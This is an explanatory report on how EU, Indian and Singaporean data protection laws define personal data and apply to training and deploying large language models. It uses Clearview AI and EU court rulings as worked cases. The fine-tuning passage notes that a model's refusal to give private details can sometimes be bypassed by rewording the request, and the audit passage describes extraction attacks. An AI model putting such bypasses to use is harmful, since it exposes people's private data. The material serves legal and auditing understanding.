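# How National Definitions of Personal Data Differ, and What This Means for AI Models Used Worldwide

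## The three laws and the steps of training a model

A data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Well over a hundred countries have one. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from trillions of words. Much of this text comes from the open web, which contains people's names, addresses, disputes and illnesses. A developer usually trains a model once and offers it in many countries. Those countries disagree on which information is personal, which of it deserves extra protection, and whether people who publish something about themselves keep any protection for it. The EU, India and Singapore are useful to compare because their laws differ on all three points.

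### What a data protection law does

Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person, and each law sets its own test of who is identifiable. Information that does not meet the test falls outside the law. If a hospital replaces the names in its records with codes but keeps the list that links codes to names, the records are pseudonymized data, because someone can still trace them to patients. They become anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover, only when nobody could identify a patient by any means that people are reasonably likely to use. Many laws also give stricter protection to sensitive data, such as health data. Some contain a public-data exemption, which takes some published personal data out of the law or removes the need for consent.

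The law then places duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. India calls this party a "data fiduciary" and Singapore calls it an "organisation". A controller typically needs a legal ground for using the data, and it must keep them secure and delete them once it no longer needs them. Consent is a ground under all three laws. The GDPR adds several others, including legitimate interest, which allows use without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the controller's. India's list is shorter. Apart from consent, section 7 of its Act permits a closed set of uses that includes medical emergencies, employment and state benefits but not training a model.

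These duties cover more than people usually mean by "using" data. India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the official text of the Indian law, defines "processing" as any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, from collection and storage to erasure. The GDPR's definition is about as broad. If a developer downloads a page containing personal data, sorts it and then deletes it, each step counts as processing.

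Finally, the law gives rights to the data subject, the person the data are about (called the "data principal" in India). People can usually ask what data a controller holds about them and have mistakes corrected, and some laws also let them have the data erased. A regulator hears complaints and imposes penalties.

### The GDPR, the PDPA and the DPDP Act

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018. Each state has its own supervisory authority, such as the CNIL in France. All of these authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board, which issues joint guidance and settles disputes between them. The maximum fine for the most serious infringements, which include using data without a valid ground, is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority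 can also order a company to stop using data. Italy's authority gave OpenAI such an order in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The GDPR is fully in force, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to it, including to the definition of personal data.

Singapore's Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) in October 2012, and its main duties took effect in July 2014. The Personal Data Protection Commission enforces the Act against private organisations; the Act does not cover public agencies. It requires consent by default, with exceptions that Parliament widened in 2020. Since October 2022, the maximum penalty has been S$1 million or, for an organisation with annual turnover in Singapore above S$10 million, 10% of that turnover. The PDPA's main duties, like the GDPR's, apply to developers today.

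India's law is the awkward case because it takes effect in stages. Parliament enacted the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) on 11 August 2023, but none of it was in force for more than two years. In November 2025 the government issued the detailed Rules that the Act needed and began bringing it into force. According to the commencement note in India Code's text, the definitions and the sections that create the regulator took effect on 13 November 2025. The date for registration of consent managers, intermediaries through which people can give and withdraw consent, is one year later. Nearly everything that matters to an AI developer takes effect eighteen months after the first date: the Act's scope, the grounds for processing, the duties, the rights and the penalties. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025), a bulletin from a professional association for privacy specialists,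 gives that date as 13 May 2027. *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*, from the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, gives 14 May because it counts from publication in the official gazette a day later.

In January 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed cutting the compliance period from eighteen months to twelve for "significant data fiduciaries", according to *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* (2026), an article by the law firm S.S. Rana & Co. on the Chambers and Partners website. These are controllers that the government designates based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. They must appoint a data protection officer based in India, hire an independent auditor, assess their impact on people's rights every twelve months, and check that their algorithms pose no risk to those rights. The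 firm thought that companies running AI systems could be designated.

There is no sign that the ministry adopted the shorter period. In September 2026 the deadline was still May 2027, and the country's largest lender aimed to comply by December, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* (2026) also gives May 2027 as the date for businesses' key duties. Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026) records that the consent-manager stage began on its original date, 13 November 2026. The government did adjust some details through an order that clarified the duty to audit and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

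A developer that collects Indian posts in December 2026 breaches no duty under the DPDP Act, because the duties will not yet bind anyone. But storage and use are also processing, so on the Act's wording, a training set that the developer still holds in May 2027 comes under whatever duties then apply to it.

It is unclear whether anyone will be in place to enforce the Indian rules. The Data Protection Board of India exists in law, and in May 2026 the ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members. The ministry had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The Act also faces a challenge in the Supreme Court, which has stressed the need to balance privacy against press freedom. In October the court issued notice on a request to suspend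 the disputed provisions and set the next hearing for 17 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

The maximum of ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) usually cited in press coverage of the Indian penalties applies only to a failure to take reasonable security safeguards. The Schedule to the Act sets maximums of ₹200 crore for failing to report a data breach or for breaking the rules on children's data, and ₹50 crore for any breach of the Act that it does not list separately. Processing personal data without consent or another legal ground is one of those unlisted breaches, and the Board may impose a penalty only if it finds the breach "significant".

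The three ceilings scale very differently. Take a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, of which S$200 million comes from Singapore, that trains on personal data without any valid ground. The most it could owe is €400 million under the GDPR, S$20 million under the PDPA, and 500 million rupees under the DPDP Act, which is around €5 million at 100 rupees to the euro. Regulators seldom go near their maximum, so the comparison is crude. A large company might in any case worry more about section 37 of the Indian Act: once a controller has incurred penalties in two or more instances, the Board can advise the government to block public access to its service. (India Code's commencement note lists this section under both 2025 and 2027, presumably by mistake.)

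### From web page to finished model

Training begins with collecting text. Automated programs called crawlers save the text of billions of web pages, and developers add books, licensed archives and sometimes their own users' conversations. Crawlers copy pages regardless of where the author lives or whom the page describes. Most of the legal questions arise when a page is copied: which country's law applies to it, whether it contains personal data, whether it matters that the page is public, and whether a stricter rule applies because the page discusses, for example, someone's health.

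During filtering, software discards spam, broken pages and duplicates, and some developers also try to remove personal details. Simple pattern-matching finds most email addresses and phone numbers because they have recognisable formats. A sentence in which a named person mentions an illness has no fixed format, so a second program has to read and classify it, which is itself processing of health data. If the developer replaces names with codes or placeholders, the remaining question is whether the text still identifies someone.

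In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text. Software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a single prediction, called the loss, is

loss = −ln p(actual next token).

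The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. The weights are the numbers, billions or more, that determine what the model outputs. Once training ends, the developer keeps and runs these weights. They don't store web pages as files, and nobody can look up a person in them as in a database.

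Even so, a model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word because of its training objective. For most text, the model can lower its loss by learning general patterns, such as grammar or the fact that Paris usually follows "the capital of France is". But no general pattern predicts which medicine a particular private person takes, so the model can get better at predicting a sentence with that information only by adjusting its weights to that specific sentence. The effect of one brief adjustment among trillions mostly disappears, but it can last if the passage appears on many pages, or if the passage is unusual and the model is large. Memorization is the storage in the weights of specific training text that the model can reproduce.

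Small differences in the probability of each token can greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage. Suppose a model generates text by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities. If it gives each correct token in a 20-token passage a probability of 0.5, it will reproduce the whole passage about once in a million attempts. At 0.9, it will do so about once in eight. Lawyers therefore begin to ask at pretraining whether the weights themselves contain personal data. Developers can use differential privacy as a precaution during pretraining or fine-tuning. This training method mathematically limits how much any one item can change the model, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

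A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller collection of data, typically example conversations and human judgments about which answers are better. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to decline requests for private details. A model that declines may still have the details in its weights, and a differently worded request sometimes retrieves them. Customers can also fine-tune models. A hospital that fine-tunes one on its patient letters decides why and how to use those letters, so it probably becomes a controller in its own right.

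Deployment makes a model available to the public through an app, a programming interface, or a downloadable file of weights. The model can then disclose information about a person to a stranger. Developers often add an output filter, software that blocks certain answers without changing the weights. Auditors test what the model has retained either by extraction, which means querying it until memorized text comes out, or by membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. They have to check where an answer comes from, because many chatbots search the web while they reply. A correct statement about someone's health may come from a page the chatbot just opened, even if the weights contain nothing about that person.

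The last stage can come at any time after collection, when a person asks the developer what data it holds about them or asks it to correct or delete something. Deleting a page from a stored training set is routine. Removing the page's influence from the weights is harder, because that influence is spread across a vast number of values that the model also uses for everything else. The developer can retrain from scratch without the page, which is slow and expensive, or attempt machine unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the page. It can instead leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's output. Which of these the law requires, if any, depends on whether the law applies to the weights.

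### Three posts about insulin

One example covers all of these stages. Three people, one each in Lyon, Pune and Singapore, post publicly under their own names that they take insulin. A stranger copies each post to another site. A US developer trains a model on all six pages and offers it in all three countries.

The statement, the developer and the model are the same each time, so any difference in the outcome has to come from the law. The example includes two pages with the same sentence because some rules depend on who made the information public, and the data subject published only the original. Having two pages also gives the model two chances to learn the sentence. If the developer's software detects the duplicate and drops one page, it will generally choose which to keep without regard to who published it.

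The definitions matter to this developer at three points. Before training, they affect which of the six pages may go into the training set, and on what conditions. When an auditor later gets the model to state that the person in Pune takes insulin, they affect whether this counts as a leak of personal data, and whether a similar statement about the person in Lyon would too. If any of the three people then asks the developer to remove the information, the definitions affect whether it must delete a page, alter the weights, filter the answers, or do nothing.

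## Which country's law applies to a record in a global training set

Each of these definitions matters to the US developer only if the law containing it applies to what the developer does. Each law has its own territorial test and nothing coordinates them, so several laws can apply to one post, or none. The GDPR's test depends on where the company has offices, where the data subject is and whom the company serves. India's test combines where the data is processed with where the customers are. In Singapore, the place where a company handles the data determines whether the law applies.

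### The three territorial tests

Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the EU, meaning a stable presence such as a branch or sales office. It applies to processing "in the context of the activities" of that establishment, wherever the processing happens and the data subjects live. The EU's Court of Justice read this phrase broadly in a 2014 case about Google, under the directive that preceded the GDPR. Google's Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising, but the advertising paid for the search engine, so the court held that EU law covered the US parent's indexing of web pages. By the same reasoning, if a US developer's Paris office sells chatbot subscriptions, the GDPR arguably also covers the model's training in the US, including training on the post from Pune.

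Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers companies with no EU establishment. It applies only to data about people who are in the EU, whatever their nationality, and only if the processing relates to offering them goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A chatbot with French subscribers and prices in euros almost certainly counts as a service offered to people in the EU, but a website does not count merely because they can open it.

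The person in Lyon may never have used the chatbot, and the Article can be read as protecting only people to whom the company offers something. *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a UK Upper Tribunal ruling on facial recognition, cites an earlier appeal judgment, *Soriano*, which noted this narrow reading but did not adopt it because no party had argued for it. Regulators have not adopted it either. In 2023, Italy's authority required OpenAI to inform people who had never used ChatGPT that the company had trained on their data.

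Section 3 of India's DPDP Act, which takes effect in May 2027, covers any processing of digital personal data inside India, as well as processing abroad "in connection with any activity related to offering of goods or services" to people in India. Training a model and then selling access to it in India probably meets that description. The section does not require the data to be about people in India, so on a literal reading the developer would also have to follow Indian law for the post from Lyon. Parliament probably did not intend this, but no court has ruled on it.

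The Indian Act has no monitoring test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* points out that a withdrawn 2019 bill would have covered foreign companies that profile people in India. Under the Act as passed, a foreign company that offers nothing in India can scrape and profile people there without any duty to them.

India also exempts much of its outsourcing industry from most of the Act's duties, including the need for consent. The exemption, in section 17(1)(d), covers firms in India that process data about people outside the country under a contract with a foreign client. These firms must still keep the data secure. If a company in Bengaluru labels training text for the US developer, the exemption covers the posts from Lyon and Singapore but not the post from Pune, even if all three arrive in one file.

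Singapore's PDPA has no special clause for foreign companies, but its definition of "organisation" includes companies formed abroad with no office in the country. Under the regulator's guidance, the Act's duties apply to organisations that collect, use or disclose personal data in Singapore. A developer that trains on servers in Singapore is therefore covered for all six pages. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a crawler in Virginia copies a page from a server in Singapore, because the collection could be said to happen in either place. If the finished model tells a user in Singapore that a named person takes insulin, there is a stronger argument that the developer has disclosed personal data there.

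### The Clearview AI cases

The main test of the GDPR's reach over a foreign scraper concerns Clearview AI, a US company that collects photographs of faces from the open web. Its software converts each face into a list of numbers and stores similar faces close together. Police forces and other clients upload a picture and receive matching ones, with links to the source pages. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by about 75 million a day. Clearview had no UK office. UK clients had run 721 searches during a trial in 2019–20, but by the time the regulator acted, Clearview's clients were all outside the UK, in countries such as the US, Brazil and Mexico. The case therefore depended on whether the GDPR's rule on monitoring people's behaviour applied.

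The UK kept the GDPR's text in its own law after Brexit. In May 2022 its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.55 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In October 2023 a lower tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The tribunal accepted that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring by its clients, but thought that work for foreign police and security bodies fell outside the regulation.

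The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that a private company is not exempt merely because its customers are foreign governments. It also found that Clearview itself monitors people, because monitoring does not require anyone to watch. The judges compared the database to a camera in a hotel lobby, which monitors guests even if nobody plays the recording. As an alternative basis, they held that the GDPR also covers processing related to monitoring by someone else, in this case Clearview's clients. Clearview objected that people in the UK would make up a tiny part of its search results. The tribunal answered that the monitoring test has no minimum, and that proportionality matters only when setting a penalty.

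This reasoning carries over only partly to language models. The tribunal accepted that just gathering data about behaviour is probably not monitoring. Clearview went further by arranging its material by person so that clients could look people up. Its images of one man indicated that he might have a child, had been in Memphis, drank alcohol, carried a handgun and had more than one police mugshot. A text training set is not arranged by person, and a developer normally does not build it to profile anyone. But the tribunal's definition of monitoring includes storing and sorting data for another company to use later in profiling. The tribunal also relied partly on Clearview's own marketing, so a developer that promoted its model for background checks would be in a weaker position. Most chatbot companies fall under the GDPR anyway because they offer a service in Europe, so the monitoring test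 matters mainly for companies that scrape Europeans' data and sell elsewhere.

Clearview has appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 19–21 October 2026. The company argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the grounds using the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. According to the charity, the appeal fails if the judges agree that Clearview itself monitors people. If they disagree, they must decide whether processing related to the clients' monitoring is enough, and whether it matters that those clients are foreign states. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its ruling will not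 bind EU authorities, although they apply almost the same legal text.

Those authorities had already reached similar conclusions. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview roughly €100 million in total. They acted separately because a company without an EU establishment does not get a single lead authority. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders backed by further penalties, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The regulator also found that Clearview had failed to appoint a representative in the EU, as foreign companies under Article 3(2) generally must. After the French fine, Clearview's chief executive said that EU privacy law did not apply to the company because it had no offices or customers in France, Fortune (2024) reported.

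Clearview appears not to have paid its EU fines. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said that Clearview had neither challenged nor obeyed the EU decisions, and that the authorities had found no way to enforce them against a US company. noyb campaigns against Clearview and is not a neutral source, but its account fits Clearview's position that EU law does not apply to the company. noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travel to Europe. In the UK, the ICO cannot recover its fine while the appeal continues.

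A chatbot company with paying customers in Europe is much more exposed to enforcement, because regulators there can threaten its income, as Italy's did when it acted against ChatGPT.

### Why developers cannot sort records by country

Scraped material rarely shows where the people in it are, which makes it hard for a developer to apply each law only to the people it protects. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that about 2% of its images carried location data, since platforms usually strip it from uploaded photographs. After a legal settlement that year, the company tried to exclude Illinois. It blocked photographs with Illinois coordinates and stopped analysing faces in images from servers with Illinois internet addresses or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". A Chicago resident's portrait would pass these checks if it had no coordinates, was stored on a server in New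 York and had no such word in its web address.

Text is no easier to link to a country. A post in French may come from Lyon, Montreal or Dakar, and all three people in the example could have written in English. The web address and the server often indicate only where the platform operates. When someone copies a post to another site, the copy may lose the profile that named the author's city. Even a post that names a city shows only where its author was at the time, whereas Article 3(2) depends on whether the person is in the EU when the company makes its offer or monitors them.

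The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) acknowledges in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that it adopted for consultation in July 2026, that both the scraper and the company that receives the data may struggle to determine whose data a set contains. The Board still holds the controller responsible for showing that it complies. It notes, however, that a controller need not gather extra information about people solely to identify them for compliance. Software that guessed where every author lives would add to the personal data the developer holds.

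Such software would also make many mistakes. Suppose a training set has a billion pages about identifiable people, 100 million of them about people in the EU, and a location filter classifies 95% of pages correctly in each group. It would miss 5 million pages about people in the EU and wrongly discard 45 million about people elsewhere. Because of the 5 million pages left in, the developer would still be subject to the GDPR if it offers its chatbot in the EU, although an authority might count its attempt to filter them out in its favour when setting a fine.

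The difficulty of tracing records to a country does not protect a developer from regulators. The Upper Tribunal accepted, without evidence about any particular person, that a database of Clearview's size would inevitably include people in the UK. An authority can therefore establish jurisdiction from the size and origin of a training set, but a developer that wants to exclude a country's records has to find them individually.

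### Developers, deployers and published weights

Often one company trains a model and another offers it to users. The EDPB draft treats a scraper and an AI developer as separate controllers, in principle, if the developer trains on a data set that the scraper already collected. If the scraper follows the developer's documented instructions, it may be only a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. If the two decide together what to collect and why, they share responsibility.

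The same approach applies separately to a model's developer and its deployer. Suppose a bank in Lyon builds a customer-service tool on the US developer's model. The bank is established in the EU, so the GDPR covers its handling of customers' questions and the model's answers, but that does not automatically make the GDPR apply to the original training. If the developer sells only to businesses, it is doubtful that it offers services to "data subjects", who are individuals by definition. The wording of India's law raises the same doubt.

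However, the bank cannot ignore how the developer trained the model. The EDPB has said that deployers risk enforcement if they fail to assess models they obtain from others, according to *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Regulators can therefore pressure a foreign developer through its European customers, even if they could never collect a fine from it.

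Publishing the weights for download creates many more possible controllers. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that if someone can retrieve personal data from a model, then uploading, downloading, storing or fine-tuning the model counts as processing that data. Sending the weights abroad could also be a transfer of personal data. On this view, a Singapore company that runs the weights on its own servers uses personal data in Singapore, wherever the original crawler was. Someone who runs the model at home for private purposes is generally exempt under all three laws.

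The original developer's position is less certain. Nolte and colleagues write that the GDPR extends to researchers abroad as long as they process data from people in the EU, but they omit Article 3(2)'s requirement that the processing relate to offering those people goods or services or monitoring their behaviour in the EU. A US laboratory that posts free model weights on a US site, without directing them at Europeans, may fall outside that provision. Publication also limits what a regulator can achieve by acting against the developer, who can stop distributing the file but cannot recall existing copies or force their users to keep an output filter.

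### The three posts

The table's results are for a US developer that has no offices or servers abroad and offers its chatbot directly to individuals in all three countries. Each result applies to both the original post and the stranger's copy, because none of the territorial tests depends on who published the page. Even where a country's law applies, an exemption for public data may remove some duties.

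| Law | Lyon | Pune | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| DPDP Act, from May 2027 | Doubtful, probably not | Probably applies | Doubtful, probably not |
| PDPA, for crawling and training in the US | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | Doubtful |
| PDPA, for an answer to a user in Singapore | Doubtful, probably applies | Doubtful, probably applies | Doubtful, probably applies |

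The developer's business decisions can change these results even if the posts stay the same. If it opens a sales office in Paris, the GDPR arguably covers all six pages. If it moves training to Singapore, the PDPA does. If it moves training to its own servers in India, the DPDP Act covers all six from May 2027. If an Indian contractor did the training instead, it could use the outsourcing exemption for the four pages about people outside India. Wherever training takes place, the GDPR still covers the Lyon pages as long as the developer offers the chatbot to people in France.

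## When a person counts as identifiable

Even a law that applies to the developer covers only records that are personal data. The three posts about insulin meet every country's test because the writers used their own names. The question is harder if the developer's filtering software replaces each name with "Person 1" and leaves the rest of the post unchanged. Anyone can still paste a distinctive sentence from the edited text into a search engine and find the original page, including the name. Whether the edited text is still personal data depends on whose ability to trace it counts, and the laws differ on that.

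### Four definitions

California belongs in the comparison because its definition partly depends on what a company has promised.

| Law | Test | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 4(1) and Recital 26 | Someone can identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used | The controller's or "another person's" |
| DPDP Act, section 2(t) | The person is "identifiable by or in relation to such data" | Not stated |
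| PDPA, section 2(1) | The organisation can identify the person from the data, alone or with other information it has or is likely to have access to | The organisation's |
| California Consumer Privacy Act, section 1798.140 | The information is "reasonably capable of being associated with" a consumer or household, or someone could reasonably link it to one | Not stated |

All four definitions are in force, although the duties that depend on India's begin only in May 2027.

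Under the GDPR, a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier can identify someone, and so can a combination of physical, economic or social characteristics. Under Recital 26, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the law's articles, anyone assessing whether a person is identifiable must take into account cost, time and available technology. The assessment also includes "singling out", or picking one person out of a group without necessarily learning their name.

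India's definition is a single line with no such explanation. The withdrawn 2019 bill covered people who were "directly or indirectly" identifiable, including through combination with other information, and it defined anonymisation as an irreversible process. Parliament left all of this out of the 2023 Act. The words "in relation to" may be broad enough to cover indirect identification anyway, but no court has interpreted them.

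Singapore's definition covers data "whether true or not", so a false statement about a named person is also personal data. The regulator's guidance treats data as anonymised if there is no "serious possibility" that someone could re-identify the people in it, given the organisation's safeguards and the other information available to it. Since 2021 it has been a crime for an individual to knowingly or recklessly re-identify anonymised information without authorisation, punishable by a fine of up to S$5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

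California excludes "deidentified" information, but only if the business holding it takes reasonable precautions, publicly commits not to re-identify anyone, and binds recipients to the same rules by contract. Whether a file counts as personal information can therefore depend on whether the company holding it has met these conditions.

Under what lawyers call the objective approach, data are personal for everyone as soon as anyone can identify the person. Under the relative approach, the same data can be personal for one holder but not for another. Singapore's wording is plainly relative, and India's could support either reading.

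The choice of approach hardly matters for the edited posts, because the developer can use a search engine as easily as anyone else and may still have the unedited pages. Removing names from web text therefore seldom makes it anonymous while the original is online. The choice does matter when only one party holds the identifying information and keeps it from the others. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with two such cases.

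### Breyer and the website logs

Patrick Breyer, a politician and privacy campaigner, sued Germany over the logs of its public websites. For each visit, most of the sites stored the page requested, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address, the number a server uses to send its reply to the right place. Breyer had a dynamic address, which changes with each new connection. Only his internet provider could tell which customer had used it.

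In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether Breyer's dynamic IP address was personal data for a website operator that could not identify him alone. The Court held that it was if the operator had legal means of identifying him with the internet provider's help. German law did not allow the provider to give the operator his name directly, but after a cyberattack the operator could apparently ask the authorities to get the name from the provider and bring a prosecution. The Court held that this possibility was enough, provided the German court confirmed that it existed.

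*Breyer* also held that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. The judgment applied the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the Court has kept the same test under the GDPR.

The ruling left room for both approaches. *Breyer case of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) summarises the holding as depending on the publisher's own legal means, which suggests the relative approach. Yet the publisher could use those means only in unusual circumstances, such as an attack, and the Court still treated them as enough to make ordinary visitors identifiable. The Court did not adopt either label, and it did not have to consider what happens when a holder who can identify people sends the data to someone who can't.

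This reasoning already matters for training sets, because old forum pages and logs sometimes display IP addresses. A French website may well have a legal way to identify the people behind those addresses. A US developer that copies the page probably has a weaker one, so an address could be personal data for the website but not for the developer. If the page also shows a username that the person uses elsewhere, the developer may be able to identify them without the internet provider's help.

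### EDPS v SRB and the coded comments

The later case began when a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It asked them to register with proof of identity and then to comment through an online form. Software gave each comment a random 33-digit code. The 2,855 participants submitted 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates.

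The SRB sent 1,104 comments to Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for it. Deloitte received the codes but not the database that linked them to people. The SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and participants filed five complaints with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. A lower EU court annulled that finding in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

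In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU reversed the lower court in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author by its nature, so the Supervisor had not needed to analyse the purpose or effect of each comment.

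The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymized data are always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal for Deloitte, provided it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court reasoned that some duties, such as informing people, make no sense for a company that has no way of knowing who the people are.

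The SRB still lost on the privacy statement. A controller must tell people about likely recipients when it collects their data, and at that moment the SRB could identify every participant. Its duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them later. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, describes the judgment as explicitly confirming the relative approach. That is right for a recipient's own position, but the Court also held that the relevant perspective depends on the circumstances of the processing, and that the sender's perspective applies to the duty to inform.

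The judgment also limits how a recipient can share data that are anonymous in its hands. If nobody can rule out that a third party receiving the data has reasonable means of identifying the people, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the third party does next. The Court relied on a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers. Such a number is not personal data by itself, but it becomes personal data when a manufacturer gives it to someone who can link it to an owner, and indirectly for the manufacturer too.

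The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified anyone. The EDPS argued that nothing had prevented Deloitte from doing so, but the judges found no need to examine the point. They also did not settle whose perspective applies when a recipient merely carries out another company's instructions. The case went back to the lower court on a separate complaint about the EDPS's procedure.

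### How the EDPB would test a data set

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* turn this case law into a procedure. The Board adopted them as a draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026, so they may change. They would update an opinion from 2014.

A controller first works out for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. If it wants to use them itself, its own perspective counts. If it sends them to an independent recipient, the recipient's perspective counts. If it publishes them, it has to consider everyone who might read them, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people. A contractor that processes data on another company's behalf takes on that company's perspective, even if the contractor could never identify anyone. With this rule, the Board answers the question about instructions that the Court left open, reasoning that controllers could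 otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing.

The controller then asks whether anyone relevant could identify a person. For the Board, this means distinguishing the person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, and it does not require a name. In one example, a street camera shows several people in black suits and several people with dogs, but only one person in a suit walking a dog, so that description identifies the person. The Board also considers someone identified when an advertising company recognises their browser by a code and chooses adverts for them.

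The means of identification range from reading a document or searching the web to complex statistical analysis, and include those a company can obtain from others, for example by hiring a specialist. Data is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying someone is insignificant, though it need not be zero. The Board warns against relying on a company's lack of motivation to identify people, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

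Under the EU draft, controllers can usually assume that others will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not, such as earlier breaches or weak enforcement. A contractual ban on re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. In California, by contrast, a contract is part of the definition of deidentified data.

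The Board describes two ways to carry out the assessment. Under the contextual approach, the controller examines what each relevant party could do with the information and resources available to it. This is the legal standard, but a controller may overlook a party's abilities and wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores differences between parties and asks whether identification is possible at all. It may treat some anonymous data as personal, but it runs less risk of breaking the law. A complainant cannot use the simplified approach to prove that data are personal.

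Under either approach, the controller tests the data against three criteria.

**No Record Isolation** requires that no unique combination of characteristics in the data relates to a single person. Take a file of 10,000 patients that gives their sex, year of birth (across 80 years) and one of 100 postcode areas. There are 2 × 80 × 100 = 16,000 possible combinations. If patients were spread evenly across them, the chance that nobody else shared a given patient's combination would be

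(1 − 1/16,000)^9,999 ≈ 0.54,

so more than 5,000 patients would have a unique record. With full dates of birth, the share would rise to 99.8%. With ten-year age bands and ten large regions, there would be only 160 combinations, each shared by about 60 patients, and hardly any record would be unique. Real patients are not spread evenly, so some would stand out even then, and a list of diagnoses would make many more do so.

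**No Linkage** requires that nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey may meet this test if they contain no demographic details. A file with sex, year of birth and postcode area is easier to match, because other files contain the same details.

**No Inference** requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. Totals can fail this test. In one of the Board's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that the five on one team together earn €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

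General knowledge does not fail the test. If a bank learns from old loans that people with certain characteristics often default, it can infer something about a new applicant who was never in the data. To separate the two situations, the Board suggests a comparison. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without one person's records, and A the anonymisation process. If someone can infer the same fact about that person equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the fact does not come from the person's own records. Differential privacy builds a similar comparison into the process itself. For any set of possible results R, it guarantees that

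Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R].

The smaller the number ε, the less one person's records can affect the result.

Data that pass all three criteria are anonymous, and data that fail one may still be, but the controller has to investigate further. For example, a unique record of sex, birth year and postcode area does not identify anyone if no relevant party can connect it to a person. If the controller can link the record to another data set, it repeats the test on the combined data.

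A web-sized training set is unlikely to pass as a whole. The Board treats a mixed set as personal data unless the controller handles the anonymous part separately, and one identifiable person is enough to make a set mixed. A developer whose software successfully anonymises 99.9% of a billion pages about people still has a million pages on which it failed. The Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so a file that passes today may not pass later. It recommends periodic reassessment. (Its criteria extend to trained models, whose status raises further questions about the weights.)

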